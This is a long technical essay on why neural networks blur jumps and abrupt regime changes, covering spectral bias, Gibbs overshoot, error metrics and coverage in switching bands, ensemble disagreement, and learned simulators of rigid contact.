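Ainslie and colleagues avoided most of these assumptions. They trained networks of ordinary size with Adam, then computed K near the end of training with Adam's rescaling included. Their test problem was Poisson's equation in one dimension:

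−u″(x) = f(x), with u(0) = u(1) = 0

If f is the load on a stretched string, u is how far the string sags. The model receives the load at 128 points and must return the sag at the same points. If the load is a sine wave with k half-cycles along the string, the sag is the same wave divided by roughly (πk)². The correct answer therefore contains little fine detail, regardless of how one trains the model.

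They compared five models. The simplest had one adjustable number for each of the first 32 sine waves and ignored the rest. Two were Fourier neural operators, which convert the load into sine waves, adjust each wave and convert the result back. The other two were dense networks, which work directly on the 128 numbers. In each pair, one model had activation functions and the other was linear.

Each model trained on two kinds of random load. In "smooth" loads, the variance of wave k was proportional to 1/k⁴, so fast waves were rare and weak. In "white" loads, every wave had the same variance.

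Ainslie and colleagues show that when the model is a single matrix, the error on wave k shrinks as exp(−σₖ²t), where σₖ² is the variance of that wave in the training loads. With smooth loads, the model learns wave 10 at a ten-thousandth of the speed of wave 1, while with white loads it learns all the waves at the same speed. Poisson's equation does not affect these rates, so any bias toward low frequencies comes entirely from the data. Consistent with this, the linear dense network in the experiments solved the white-load problem to rounding error in about 4,000 steps but stalled on smooth loads.

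Data cannot be the whole explanation for the models with activation functions, because they also stalled on white loads. The dense model's error was nearly the same at all frequencies. It fell at all of them together during training, and the high frequencies all reached their final error at about the same step, so the network was not learning the higher ones more slowly.

Its relative error nevertheless rose steeply with frequency. Suppose the error is 0.0001 at every frequency k and the target's amplitude is 1/k⁴, as it roughly is for smooth loads. The relative error is then 0.01% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 10.

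The floor is flat because the eigendirections of K in the dense networks are not sine waves. By the measure that Ainslie and colleagues use, each one was spread over about 43 of the 128 waves, as expected for a direction chosen at random. Some eigendirections still have very small eigenvalues, so the error along them shrinks slowly and makes up most of what remains. Each of these slow directions leaves a little error at every frequency.

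In the dense network with activation functions, the slow directions came from coupling between training examples, because a correction for one load disturbs the output for others. With white loads, about 60% of the squared error lay in directions along which it shrank by less than one part in 100,000 per step. When the researchers removed the coupling from K, as if each load had its own copy of the parameters, none of the error lay in directions that slow.

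Adam did not remove the slow directions either. It adds a tiny constant to the number it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. By the end of training, the gradients of at least 93.5% of the parameters in the models with activation functions had fallen below this constant, so Adam was dividing nearly all of them by about the same number.

The older account did hold for the linear Fourier operator trained on smooth loads. Its eigendirections were individual sine waves, and it learned the high frequencies last.

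### Two kinds of frequency again

These results and the circle analysis concern different kinds of frequency, so the results don't refute the analysis. On the circle, k measures variation over the network's input. In the string problem, k measures variation along the string, across the 128 numbers that the network returns at once, which is more like the frequency within an image. The correct map from load to sag is linear, so it has no high frequencies in the sense of spectral bias used here.

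The flat floor is not very surprising, because a dense network has no built-in information about which of its outputs are neighbours. If the 128 points were shuffled before training, the shuffled problem would be equivalent to the original for an untrained network. There is therefore no obvious reason why the network would be biased towards patterns that look smooth along the string.

The revision is also compatible with the results of Heinlein and Taraz, who found larger errors in coefficients that change quickly with a system's starting state. They measured variation over the network's input, whereas Ainslie and colleagues measured it over the output.

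More generally, frequencies have their own learning speeds only when the eigendirections of K are close to sine waves and have different eigenvalues. Ainslie and colleagues show that the first condition can hold without the second, using a simple curve-fitting model that adds sine waves with adjustable heights. If the sample points make the waves independent of one another, as suitable even spacing does, gradient descent learns every frequency at the same speed. If the points are badly placed, the waves become coupled and the error in one of them can temporarily grow.

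### What the two accounts imply for a jump

The amplitudes of the waves in a jump fall only as 1/k, compared with 1/k⁴ for the smooth-load solutions. With a flat error of 0.0001 and an amplitude of 1 at k = 1, the amplitude would not fall to the level of the error until k = 10,000. A grid of 128 points has only 128 such waves, so all of their amplitudes would be larger than the error. The relative error would still rise with frequency, but much more gently than for a smooth target. Ainslie and colleagues saw the same tendency in their experiments, where the relative error grew more slowly with white loads, whose solutions contain more fine detail. A steep rise in relative error can therefore reflect a very smooth target, and a network has not necessarily learned a switch well just because the rise is gentle.

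If a kernel like the one on the circle governs training, the network learns waves up to a frequency that grows as the square root of the training time. The waves it has not yet learned are in phase at a jump, so the error concentrates there, and the network replaces the jump with a slope. Halving the width of the slope takes about four times as much training time. With fixed hidden weights and eigenvalues that fall as 1/k⁴, where k is the frequency, it takes about 16 times as much.

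If the flat floor were made of random-looking patterns, the error would instead appear as a faint ripple over the whole range, without being concentrated at the jump. A plot of absolute error against position could distinguish the two cases, but a plot of relative error against frequency might not.

For the block on a rough surface, the slope is more likely. The friction force jumps as one of the network's inputs changes, so the relevant frequency is the one in the circle analysis. The string results apply more directly to a network that returns a whole profile at once, such as the pressure along a pipe containing a shock wave. Ainslie and colleagues did not train on jumps, so we can only guess whether a dense network would leave a ripple or a slope in that case.

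## How can a model blur a jump and still score well?

A model that blurs a jump is badly wrong over a narrow range of inputs and nearly right everywhere else, and the usual scores average the error over all inputs. Narrowing the blur lowers this average, but the error right beside the jump hardly changes. The function sign(x), which gives the friction law its jump, is simple enough to show this exactly.

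### A jump built from sine waves

Between −π and π, sign(x) is a sum of sine waves with odd frequencies:

sign(x) = (4/π) [sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …]

A sine wave with amplitude a has a mean square of a²/2, so wave k contributes 8/(π²k²) to the total variance of sign(x), which is 1. The first wave alone supplies 81% of it. Suppose a network has learned every wave up to frequency K and nothing above. The variance it is missing is

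(8/π²) [1/(K+2)² + 1/(K+4)² + …] ≈ 4/(π²(K+1))

or roughly 4/(π²K) when K is large. This comes to 4% at K = 9, when the network has learned five waves, and 0.4% at K = 99, when it has learned fifty. By the usual measure, the two models explain 96% and 99.6% of the variance.

But each of these waves is zero at x = 0, so their sum is too, for any K. Just to the right, the target is 1 and the sum is still close to 0, so the error is close to 1, half the jump from −1 to 1. Learning more waves narrows the region where the error is large but doesn't reduce the maximum error.

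In real training, the network learns the waves at the same time but at different rates. If learning times grow as k², then after a training time t the network has learned a share 1 − exp(−t/k²) of wave k, where the unit of time is how long the error in the first wave takes to fall to 37%. When t is large, the sum of these partly learned waves slopes through x = 0 with a gradient of about 1.13√t, and the missing variance is about 0.25/√t. In the table, the half-width of the slope is the distance from x = 0 at which a straight line with that gradient would reach 1.

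| Training time t | Half-width of the slope | Missing variance | Error just beside the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 2.5% | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0089 | 0.25% | about 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00089 | 0.025% | about 1 |

Making the slope ten times narrower takes a hundred times as much training. Halving the loss takes four times as much training, so an ordinary plot of loss against training steps soon looks flat. Many people stop training when the loss has not improved noticeably for a while, so they could easily stop while the network is still sharpening its jump.

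Noise makes the remaining progress even harder to see. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, four times what the blur adds at t = 10,000.

### The Gibbs overshoot

Cutting the sum off at K also makes it overshoot. With K = 9, the sum climbs to about 1.18 at x = π/10 and then ripples around 1. With a larger K, the peak moves closer to the jump but stays almost as high, exceeding the correct value by about 9% of the full jump. This is the Gibbs phenomenon, described by Henry Wilbraham in 1848 and by Josiah Willard Gibbs in 1899.

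The abrupt cutoff causes the overshoot. Removing every wave above K has the same effect as replacing each value of the function with a weighted average of the values around it, in which some weights are negative. Just to the right of the jump, some negative weights fall on the −1 side and push the average above 1, which could not happen if all the weights were positive.

Gradient descent learns progressively less of each wave as frequency rises. At t = 100, the network has learned 98% of wave 5, 56% of wave 11, 20% of wave 21 and 4% of wave 51. This gradual decline makes the negative weights smaller than they would be with an abrupt cutoff. Under the k² rule, the overshoot is about 2.8% of the jump, less than a third of the Gibbs value. For the block on a rough surface, whose friction force jumps by 1, the model would overestimate friction by about 0.028 at speeds just outside the slope.

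If training changes only the output weights, and learning times grow as k⁴, the shares drop more sharply with frequency, so the overshoot should be closer to 9%.

### What a network can represent

The blur does not arise because the network is too small. The steep ramp that two ReLUs can form has the equation:

r(x) = [ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x − w)]/w − 1

This function is −1 to the left of −w, rises in a straight line to +1 at w, and stays at +1 to the right. For w = 0.001, the output weights have to be 1,000, or about 32 in each layer if the network splits this factor between its two layers. Random initial weights are usually much smaller, and many people train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

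No network made of ReLU or tanh units can match a jump everywhere, because its output is a continuous function. Suppose the target jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, where the network's output is c. Very close to 0, the output is still about c on both sides, so the error on at least one side is about 1 or more, whatever c is. The well-known theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired does not cover this case. For a jump, the average error can be as small as one likes, but the largest error cannot fall below half the jump.

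Rounding errors also limit how many wave patterns a network can reproduce stably. Zhang and colleagues give rough estimates of this limit for a network with one layer of fixed, evenly spread ReLUs. With one input, it is about 24 patterns in single precision and 1,351 in double precision. With ten inputs, it is only about 2 and 5 in each direction.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how fast such a network learns when its units can move. They proved that halving the error in wave m takes at least on the order of m² steps. The proof covers networks with one input, one hidden layer and at least m⁴ units, as long as the squares of the output weights do not vary too much from unit to unit. This supports the k² rule without assuming a frozen kernel. The result is a lower bound, so training could be slower.

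Rahaman and colleagues suggested that few parameter settings produce high frequencies. Zhang and colleagues later proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the share of settings that fit a fast oscillation well shrinks exponentially as the frequency rises.

### Average error, largest error and error in the band

The friction law shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose velocities are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the range from which Murari and colleagues drew their starting velocities. Suppose also that the model replaces the jump in friction with a straight slope of half-width w and gets everything else right. Murari and colleagues define the switching band as the states within 0.05 of the switching surface, so the band covers 2.5% of the velocities here. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it has the same units as the force.

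| Error in the friction force | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all velocities | 0.0042 | 0.00042 |
| RMS error, all velocities | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| RMS error in the switching band | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Largest error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the RMS error is about six times as large in the band as overall. A smooth neural ODE that Murari and colleagues trained on this oscillator had a similar gap, with an error of 0.417 in the band and 0.087 overall.

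A score based on explained variance looks even better, because the spring and the periodic push make the acceleration vary far more than friction does. If positions are spread evenly between −3 and 3 and all phases of the push are equally common, the slope with w = 0.1 leaves only about 0.1% of the variance in acceleration unexplained. Replacing friction with a drag proportional to velocity, which has no jump, would still explain 98.4% of the variance. But in that model, a steady push too weak to overcome friction would make the block creep instead of leaving it stuck.

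The largest error has the opposite problem. For a true jump it is always at least half the size of the jump, so we cannot use it to tell a good model from a bad one. We also see it only if some test cases land close enough to the switching surface. If the blur covers 0.1% of cases, a random test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

The largest error is more informative when the target is steep but continuous, like the force from a stiff contact. When Zhang and colleagues fitted arctan(25x) with 1,000 ReLUs, the largest error fell from 0.072 in single precision to 0.0001 in double precision, an improvement that would be impossible if the target had a true jump.

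For a jump, it may be more useful to report how far the blur extends. With a tolerance of 0.05 in the friction force, the slope with w = 0.1 is out of tolerance up to a speed of 0.09, and the slope with w = 0.01 only up to 0.009. An engineer can compare these limits with the machine's operating speeds.

The error in the band is also useful, but it depends on the band's width. For w = 0.01, it rises from 0.13 to 0.29 if the band shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 on either side of the switch, so it is worth reporting the error for more than one width. The share of points in the band also depends on the data. A block that often sticks spends much of its time at zero velocity, so its recorded trajectories may have far more than 2.5% of their points in the band, while a recording of long, fast slides may have almost none.

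### Intervals that are right on average

Many models give a range with each prediction, such as an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it. Conformal prediction is a popular way to get the coverage right without knowing how the model works. The simplest version is to measure the size of the model's errors on examples it did not train on, then find the value that 95% of these errors stay below. Every new prediction gets an interval extending that far on either side. If new cases come from the same source as the examples, the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average.

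This guarantee can hold even if every interval in the switching band misses the true value. Suppose the band holds 2.5% of cases and all the errors there exceed 0.1, while errors elsewhere follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Out of 1,000 new cases, 25 fall in the band. 95% intervals can miss 50 cases, so they can miss all 25 in the band and another 25 of the 975 outside it. Intervals of ±0.022 would do this, giving coverage of 0% in the band, 97.4% outside it and 95% overall.

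Intervals of ±0.020 would have been enough without the band. The failures in the band make the intervals everywhere else slightly too wide, while every interval inside the band is still far too narrow.

In this example, 99% intervals would reveal a problem. They can miss only 10 cases in 1,000, so they have to cover some of the cases in the band, and their half-width jumps from 0.022 to more than 0.1. If all the errors were normally distributed, 0.026 would have been enough. Such a jump suggests that a small group of cases has much larger errors, although it doesn't show where they are. This check works only if the band holds more than 1% of cases.

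A safety engineer would usually want conditional coverage, meaning 95% coverage at every input, not just on average. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee this exactly without strong assumptions about the data, so they study how to measure departures from it.

A common approach is to sort the test cases into groups and compare the coverage in each, but the result depends on how the tester chooses the groups. If a tester grouped the block's states by position, each group would contain a small piece of the switching band and show about 95% coverage.

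Another approach is to search for the slice of the input space with the worst coverage, subject to a minimum size. If a slice has to hold at least 10% of the cases, the switching band can make up only a quarter of it, and the slice's coverage would be about 73%. That is low, but a search through many slices will also find some with low coverage by chance.

Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the interval will contain the true value. If the coverage is 95% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always giving a 95% chance. If a classifier does better on cases it did not train on, the coverage must be uneven, and its predictions indicate where. The size of the improvement estimates how far the coverage typically is from its target.

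They tested these methods on artificial data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the amount of noise. One set of 90% intervals had the same width everywhere, so its coverage was uneven, while the other had the correct width at every input. With 1,500 test cases, the group-based measure was almost the same for both, at 0.016 for the uneven intervals and 0.014 for the correct ones. The worst-slice search gave coverage of 74% for the uneven intervals and 79% for the correct ones. The classifier estimated an average departure of 0.091 for the uneven intervals, where the true value was 0.098, and about zero for the correct ones.

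In the friction example, the average departure is about 0.048. Half of it comes from the band, where coverage is 95 points too low for 2.5% of cases, and half from everywhere else, where coverage is slightly too high. A classifier that failed to find the band would underestimate the departure. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, as a fast default. Decision trees split the data at thresholds, so they should be better than a smooth neural network at isolating a narrow band. But coverage in the artificial test changed gradually across the inputs, and a thin band of failures may be harder to find.

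When the switching surface is known, a simpler check is to collect extra test cases near it and measure coverage there directly. The classifier is more useful when nobody knows where the switches are.

### When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. People often treat disagreement among the members as a sign that the prediction is uncertain. But if every member blurs the jump in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

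In a very wide network, the error along an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). If y is the target's component along that direction and f₀ is the component of an ensemble member's initial output, the member's remaining error is exp(−λt)(y − f₀). Since y is the same for every member, the spread among members is exp(−λt) times the spread of f₀, so the disagreement shrinks at the same rate as the error. If the members start with nearly flat outputs and the spread of f₀ is 5% of y, the disagreement will remain about 5% of the error however long they train.

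*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ensembles more generally. Where training determines the predictions, disagreement between ensemble members collapses, even if the model is still missing information that matters. Elsewhere, disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its size depends on how large those weights were.

Networks of ordinary width can also disagree because they may put the slope in slightly different places. Suppose each member replaces the friction jump with a slope of half-width 0.1, and the centres of the slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.005. The members' predictions at the switch then vary by only about 0.025, although the error just beside the switch is 0.5. If the slopes had a half-width of 0.001 instead, the same differences in position would make some members predict +0.5 where others predict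 −0.5. An ensemble is therefore much better at revealing uncertainty about the location of a sharp switch than at revealing a blur that all its members share.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives an example of an ensemble whose members share an error where the target varies quickly. The target oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and slowly on the right, where there is a lot. The ensemble was clearly wrong on the left, yet its members largely agreed. The networks also estimated the noise, and their estimates on the left were far too high because they included the networks' own errors.

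Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to regularisation, any technique that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. Spectral bias would produce the same pattern, as would a shortage of data in the left 40% of the range, which contained less than a fifth of the examples. The experiment does not separate these causes, but it shows that agreement among members is poor evidence that they are right.

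They also point out that the members of a standard ensemble all train on the same data. If that data has a gap around a switch, the members may all place the switch at nearly the same point in the gap, though networks trained on a different sample might place it elsewhere. When they trained networks on 20 separate datasets, with 10 random starts for each, the predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of ten. Giving each member a resampled version of the same data helps only partly. They recommend treating an ensemble's uncertainty estimate as a lower bound and checking for shared errors on held-out data.

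Studies of robots suggest that disagreement among models tracks their error best in familiar conditions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between five models' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the robot's actions resembled those in training. With random actions, it was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Even when an ensemble's disagreement ranks the errors correctly, it can be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble of independently trained models of a robot's motion on predictions 100 steps ahead. Intervals that should have contained the truth 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time. The original ensemble, whose members shared part of their network, was about twice as bad. Multiplying the intervals by a constant can correct the average, but if the members all blur the jump in the same way,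 the scaled intervals have the same weakness in the switching band as the conformal intervals.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble on an abrupt regime change. Their simulated robot pushes a block across a floor, and the ensemble's three models predict what its camera will see next. On the normal floor, the models' disagreement correlated at 0.56 with the error in the block's predicted position one step ahead, but at only 0.22 by 15 steps. When the floor suddenly became slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A lighting change that did not affect the block's motion raised disagreement by 13%.

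The models largely ignored the block's motion between the camera frames they received, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed. This, rather than spectral bias, was the cause here. When Khan and Šiljak removed the motion by repeating the current frame, the error one step ahead changed by no more than a few percent. They trained their three models much less than the original version of the system was trained, but the original ignored the block's motion too.

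The gap between each prediction and the next camera frame did double on the slippery floor. A robot can measure this gap without knowing the block's true position. However, the measurement arrives one step late, so the robot can use it to detect that the floor has changed, but not to predict that a planned movement will cross onto ice.

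## Can networks learn impacts from data?

A collision changes an object's velocity almost instantly, so impacts are a good test of whether networks can learn abrupt regime changes. Two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite answers. In 2021, one found that networks learned hard contact much less well than soft contact, and attributed this to a bias toward smooth functions. About a year later, the other found that a different type of network could learn hard contact from a handful of examples. Both studied tosses of the same 10-centimetre cube, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

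### A mass falling onto soft or stiff ground

To isolate the effect of abruptness, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, varied only the stiffness of a contact, which is how hard it resists penetration. In their simplest experiment, a point mass starts 1 metre above the ground, and a network has to predict its velocity one second later from its starting velocity. In the air, only gravity acts on the mass. Below the surface, the ground acts as a damped spring:

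d²z/dt² = −kz − 2√k dz/dt − 9.81

where z is the height and k is the stiffness. They trained 100 networks at each of two stiffnesses, giving each network its own set of 20 noisy training examples. At k = 2,500, the mean squared error against the true curve was 413% higher than at k = 100, and the variance between networks was 309% higher. The training loss was 197% higher, even though they had tuned the training settings separately for each stiffness.

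Much of this may come from having so few examples. A mass thrown upwards at more than about 3.9 metres per second is still in the air after one second, falling at 5 or 6 metres per second. A mass thrown slightly slower has just landed, and its velocity is close to zero. By the equation above, this change happens over a range of starting velocities about 0.7 metres per second wide when k = 100, but only 0.12 wide when k = 2,500. Because the examples were spread at random over a range of 8 metres per second, about 73% of the training sets for stiff ground should have no example on the steep part of the curve, compared with 15% for soft ground.

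A network without such an example can't locate the jump exactly. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap between two examples, a straight ramp across the gap has an expected squared error one third lower than a step in the middle. Smoothing is then a sensible guess, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the networks would still smooth the jump if they had plenty of data.

### A simulated die

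The main experiment used far more data. Parmar and colleagues simulated a die, a cube weighing 0.37 kilograms, as it hit the floor and tumbled to rest. They used MuJoCo, a popular physics simulator that lets objects sink slightly into each other and then pushes them apart. The penetration depth r approximately follows

d²r/dt² = −b dr/dt − kr

where b is the damping, which they raised along with k. By this equation, when a corner of the hardest die touches the floor, the damping removes about 70% of its downward speed within one time step of 6.74 milliseconds. For the softest die, the figure is about 14%. So the next velocity jumps at the moment of contact in both cases, but the jump is about five times as large for the hard die.

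Even the hard die, whose stiffness was comparable to MuJoCo's default, sank 12 millimetres into the floor. Real rigid objects often deform too little to see. Parmar and colleagues therefore warn that common simulated benchmarks may make contact look easier to learn than it is.

They tried ordinary dense networks, which received only the current state, and recurrent networks, which received a sequence of past states. The best model at every stiffness was a recurrent network called a GRU that took 16 time steps as input and predicted the next velocity. They trained it on 50 to 5,000 tosses.

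A stiff system may also be harder to predict because small measurement errors matter more. To allow for this, they used MuJoCo itself as an "oracle". It knew the exact law of motion but started from the same noisy measurements as the networks, with errors of around a millimetre in position and a degree in rotation. They then split the test error into three parts:

test error = oracle error + (training error − oracle error) + (test error − training error)

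Noise causes the oracle error, so even a perfect model would have it. The difference between training error and oracle error measures how much worse the network does than a perfect model on examples it has already seen. The difference between test error and training error is the generalisation error, the extra error on new examples.

| | Soft | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness k | 100 | 300 | 2,500 |
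| Average deepest penetration | 40 mm | 26 mm | 12 mm |
| Oracle's mean squared error, one step ahead | 0.0032 | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| Oracle's position error over 50 steps, as a share of the die's width | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

The oracle's one-step error was 26 times as large for the hard die as for the soft one, but this error accounted for only about half of the training error on the hard die. With the most data, the networks' excess training error was nearly ten times as large for the hard die as for the soft one, and the gap in generalisation error was about as large. Increasing the number of tosses from 50 to 5,000 cut the generalisation error more than a hundredfold for the soft and medium dice, but less than tenfold for the hard die.

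Scale probably explains part of the gap in training error. An impact of the hard die lasts about a fifth as long, so the velocity changes about five times as much per step. If a network got every change wrong by the same percentage, its total squared error would be about five times as large for the hard die.

However, scale doesn't explain the results for rollouts, which are long predictions made by feeding a model's output back in as its next input. Over rollouts of 50 steps, about a third of a second, models of the hard die trained on 5,000 tosses had larger position and rotation errors than models of the soft die trained on only 50 tosses. The oracle's errors were at least ten times smaller than the networks' and rose only moderately with stiffness. The hard die was therefore still quite predictable, and the networks had failed to learn to predict it.

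### Was a bias toward smoothness to blame?

Parmar and colleagues argue that training tends to select the smoothest function that fits the data, whereas contact is abrupt. They expected this mismatch to raise the generalisation error. They also expected a higher training error, because stiff contact makes the loss harder to minimise. Both errors did rise, but this supports their explanation only indirectly, because they did not measure which frequencies the networks had learned or whether the errors were concentrated around the moment of contact. Noise in the measured states could also have blurred the contact.

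Weight decay encourages smooth functions, but tuning led to no weight decay in the best models of the hard die, so it is a less likely cause of the errors. If a preference for smoothness caused them, it came from somewhere else in the training or the architecture.

The recurrent networks may have relied on a different kind of smoothness. They always beat the dense networks at predicting one step ahead but did worse in rollouts of the hard die. Parmar and colleagues speculate that recurrent networks can extrapolate from recent velocities, which works when motion is smooth in time and fails at an impact. That would be a problem with frequency over time rather than with spectral bias.

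### Graph networks and the real cube

*Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim that deep networks cannot model rigid contact accurately without special contact modules. Its real-world data came from *ContactNets* (2020), which recorded 570 usable tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden surface at 148 frames per second. It compared the graph networks with results from *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), which fitted three engineered simulators (Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet) to tosses of the same cube. The graph networks predicted the tosses more accurately than the engineered simulators, even when trained on only 8 to 16 tosses.

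A graph network represents the cube as points, called nodes, connected by edges. The inputs for each node include its recent velocity and its distance from the floor, and those for each edge include the displacement between its two ends. One small network turns the information on each edge into a message, and another updates each node using the messages that reach it. After several rounds, the model predicts an acceleration for every node. The predicted points may no longer form a perfect cube, so a final step finds the rigid motion that fits them best.

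Giving the network the height of each corner makes the switching surface much simpler. The cube touches the floor when its lowest corner reaches height zero, but which corner is lowest depends on how the cube is turned. If the network receives only the position of the centre and the orientation, the switching surface is therefore curved, with creases where the lowest corner changes. With corner heights as inputs, contact always begins at height zero. All the corners also share the same small networks, so a toss in which one corner lands helps the model predict landings on the other seven.

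The jump is just as sharp as before, so the network still has to learn high frequencies. But it can learn one simple rule from many examples, instead of learning where the jump is for every orientation.

Allen and colleagues tested this by removing or changing parts of the model. When they removed the mesh of points and predicted the acceleration and rotation of the whole cube directly, the errors became very large and the cube sank far into the floor. When they used absolute instead of relative positions, the predictions became unstable. With a single round of messages, the model did about as well on the simulated dice as the GRU from the earlier study and was less affected by stiffness than the GRU. The full graph network did better than the GRU and was not particularly sensitive to stiffness.

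They also compared activation functions and found that ReLU did no better than smoother functions such as softplus. In the kernel theory, a smoother activation function gives smaller eigenvalues at high frequencies, so a network that uses it should learn a jump more slowly. The lack of this effect suggests that slow learning of high frequencies was not the main limit on these models. Training ran for up to a million steps, which may have been long enough for the difference not to matter.

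### How sharp was the learned contact?

In another test, Allen and colleagues started the cube close to 45 degrees, where a slight change in angle determines which way it falls. A graph network trained on 8,196 simulated tosses of the hard die predicted the direction correctly to within a fraction of a degree. A network trained on 256 real tosses got the direction wrong at 44.75 degrees but right at angles on either side.

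This is good evidence that the networks located the boundary correctly, but weaker evidence that they learned a sharp contact law. A toppling cube amplifies small differences by itself. If it starts at rest on an edge, a lean of 0.25 degrees grows to about 20 degrees in half a second. Even a somewhat blurred contact law could therefore produce an abrupt change from falling left to falling right.

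The real data may also be less abrupt than they seem. A corner falling at 1.5 metres per second moves about 10 millimetres between camera frames. Suppose it is at height h in one frame and stops without bouncing when it reaches the floor. In the next frame its height is h − 10 millimetres if h is more than 10 millimetres, and zero otherwise. The velocity jumps during the impact, but the next recorded height, plotted against h, has a bend rather than a jump. The amplitudes of the waves that make up a bend fall as 1/k², where k is now the frequency, while those for a jump fall as 1/k. A single ReLU can also reproduce a bend exactly. The experimenters had also coated the cube's corners with a gelatinous material to make the contact more regular.

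The graph networks also learned the simulated dice, where the next velocity does jump at contact, so these points don't explain away the result. But a network that predicts recorded positions well has not necessarily learned the jump in velocity.

### Do the two results conflict?

I don't see much conflict between the measurements.

The earlier networks did perform poorly on stiff contact, and so did the graph network when it had to describe the cube as a whole. But Allen and colleagues refute the stronger claim that deep networks need built-in contact rules to learn impacts. Their results suggest that the choice of inputs and outputs matters a great deal, and that a general bias toward smoothness does not prevent a network from learning an impact.

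In *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found a similar contrast when modelling robots made of rigid rods and flexible cables. They had about 17 minutes of simulated motion and used half of it for training. Ordinary dense networks did poorly and let the rods sink into the ground. A graph network did much better, and its position error for a three-rod robot was 30% lower than that of a physics engine designed for such robots.

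Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the graph network succeeds partly because the graph softens the rule against penetration, which smooths the contact and makes it easier to learn. The learned impact would then be slightly blurred but accurate enough for the task. They did not test this explanation directly, but penetration in their simulations stayed below 0.01% of a rod's length, so any blur in position must have been tiny.

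### Collisions between moving objects

A single cube hitting a flat floor is an easy case for a graph network, because the floor never moves. In *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of collisions. They compared MuJoCo with its contact settings fitted to the data, a graph network, and a hybrid in which a network predicted friction and a conventional solver computed the remaining contact forces. They generated 12,000 tosses with the Bullet simulator, whose contact rules differ from MuJoCo's, so MuJoCo had to fit data that its own rules didn't produce, much as it would with real collisions.

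No approach was best under all conditions. As the cubes became bouncier, the graph network's position error stayed fairly constant while the errors of the other two rose, but all three became worse at predicting rotation. The graph network and the fitted simulator generally beat the hybrid when friction varied. Both had somewhat larger errors when there were more cubes.

The graph network let moving cubes pass into each other much more than it let them sink into the floor. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. Cubes always meet the floor at the same height, but they can meet each other anywhere and from any direction, so the training data contain few examples of any particular collision.

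The inputs may also have contributed. The graph network received each node's distance from the floor, but its nodes were only the corners of the objects. Two cubes can collide face to face or edge to edge while their corners are some way apart, so the distances between nodes can be a poor indication of whether the cubes are touching.

Face interaction graph networks (FIGNet), introduced in 2023, address this by computing interactions between the faces of nearby objects instead of between their nodes. Each object also has a central node linked to all its surface nodes, so the effect of a collision can reach the far side of the object immediately. On complex shapes, FIGNet was about four times as accurate as earlier networks based on nodes or particles.

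In *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes*, Lopez-Guevara, Rubanova and colleagues (2024) removed all the connections between neighbouring points on the same surface, cutting the average number of connections from about 24,500 to 8,600. They tested the smaller model on simulations of 3 to 10 objects falling onto a floor together. After 50 steps, its position error was 0.13 metres, compared with 0.14 for the original model, and its rotation error was 16 degrees, compared with 15. The network evidently needed detailed geometry where objects might touch, but not most of the connections along their surfaces. The smaller model also produced plausible motion for objects reconstructed from photographs, although they did not compare it with the real objects' motion.

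### Learned simulators in 2026

Several newer models give the network more direct information about how close objects are to touching. *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (Rubanova, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues, 2024) represents each object by a learned function that gives the distance from any point to the object's surface. *RigidFormer* (2026) describes a transformer that receives, for each point on an object, the displacement to the nearest point on another object or the ground. The transformer matched or beat mesh-based models on standard benchmarks and ran at 83.6 frames per second, compared with 3.0 for FIGNet.

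In *RiCo*, Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) went further by giving the network an estimated signed distance, which is positive when a point is outside a nearby surface and negative when it is inside. This distance is close to the guard of an impact, the quantity that reaches zero at the switch, so the network does not have to work out where the switching surface is. Over 100 frames, their model's position errors were 31–35% lower than those of the models they compared it with, and its orientation errors were about 38% lower. Ouyang and colleagues still describe abrupt changes of motion as difficult for smooth learned models to capture.

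They also measured penetration, which is more informative about contact than average position error. The share of time that objects spent overlapping differed from that in the true simulation by 11.0%, and the average depth of overlap differed by 2.22 millimetres. Measuring penetration does not fully replace measuring the error in the switching band, because a model can keep objects apart and still send them off at the wrong speed.

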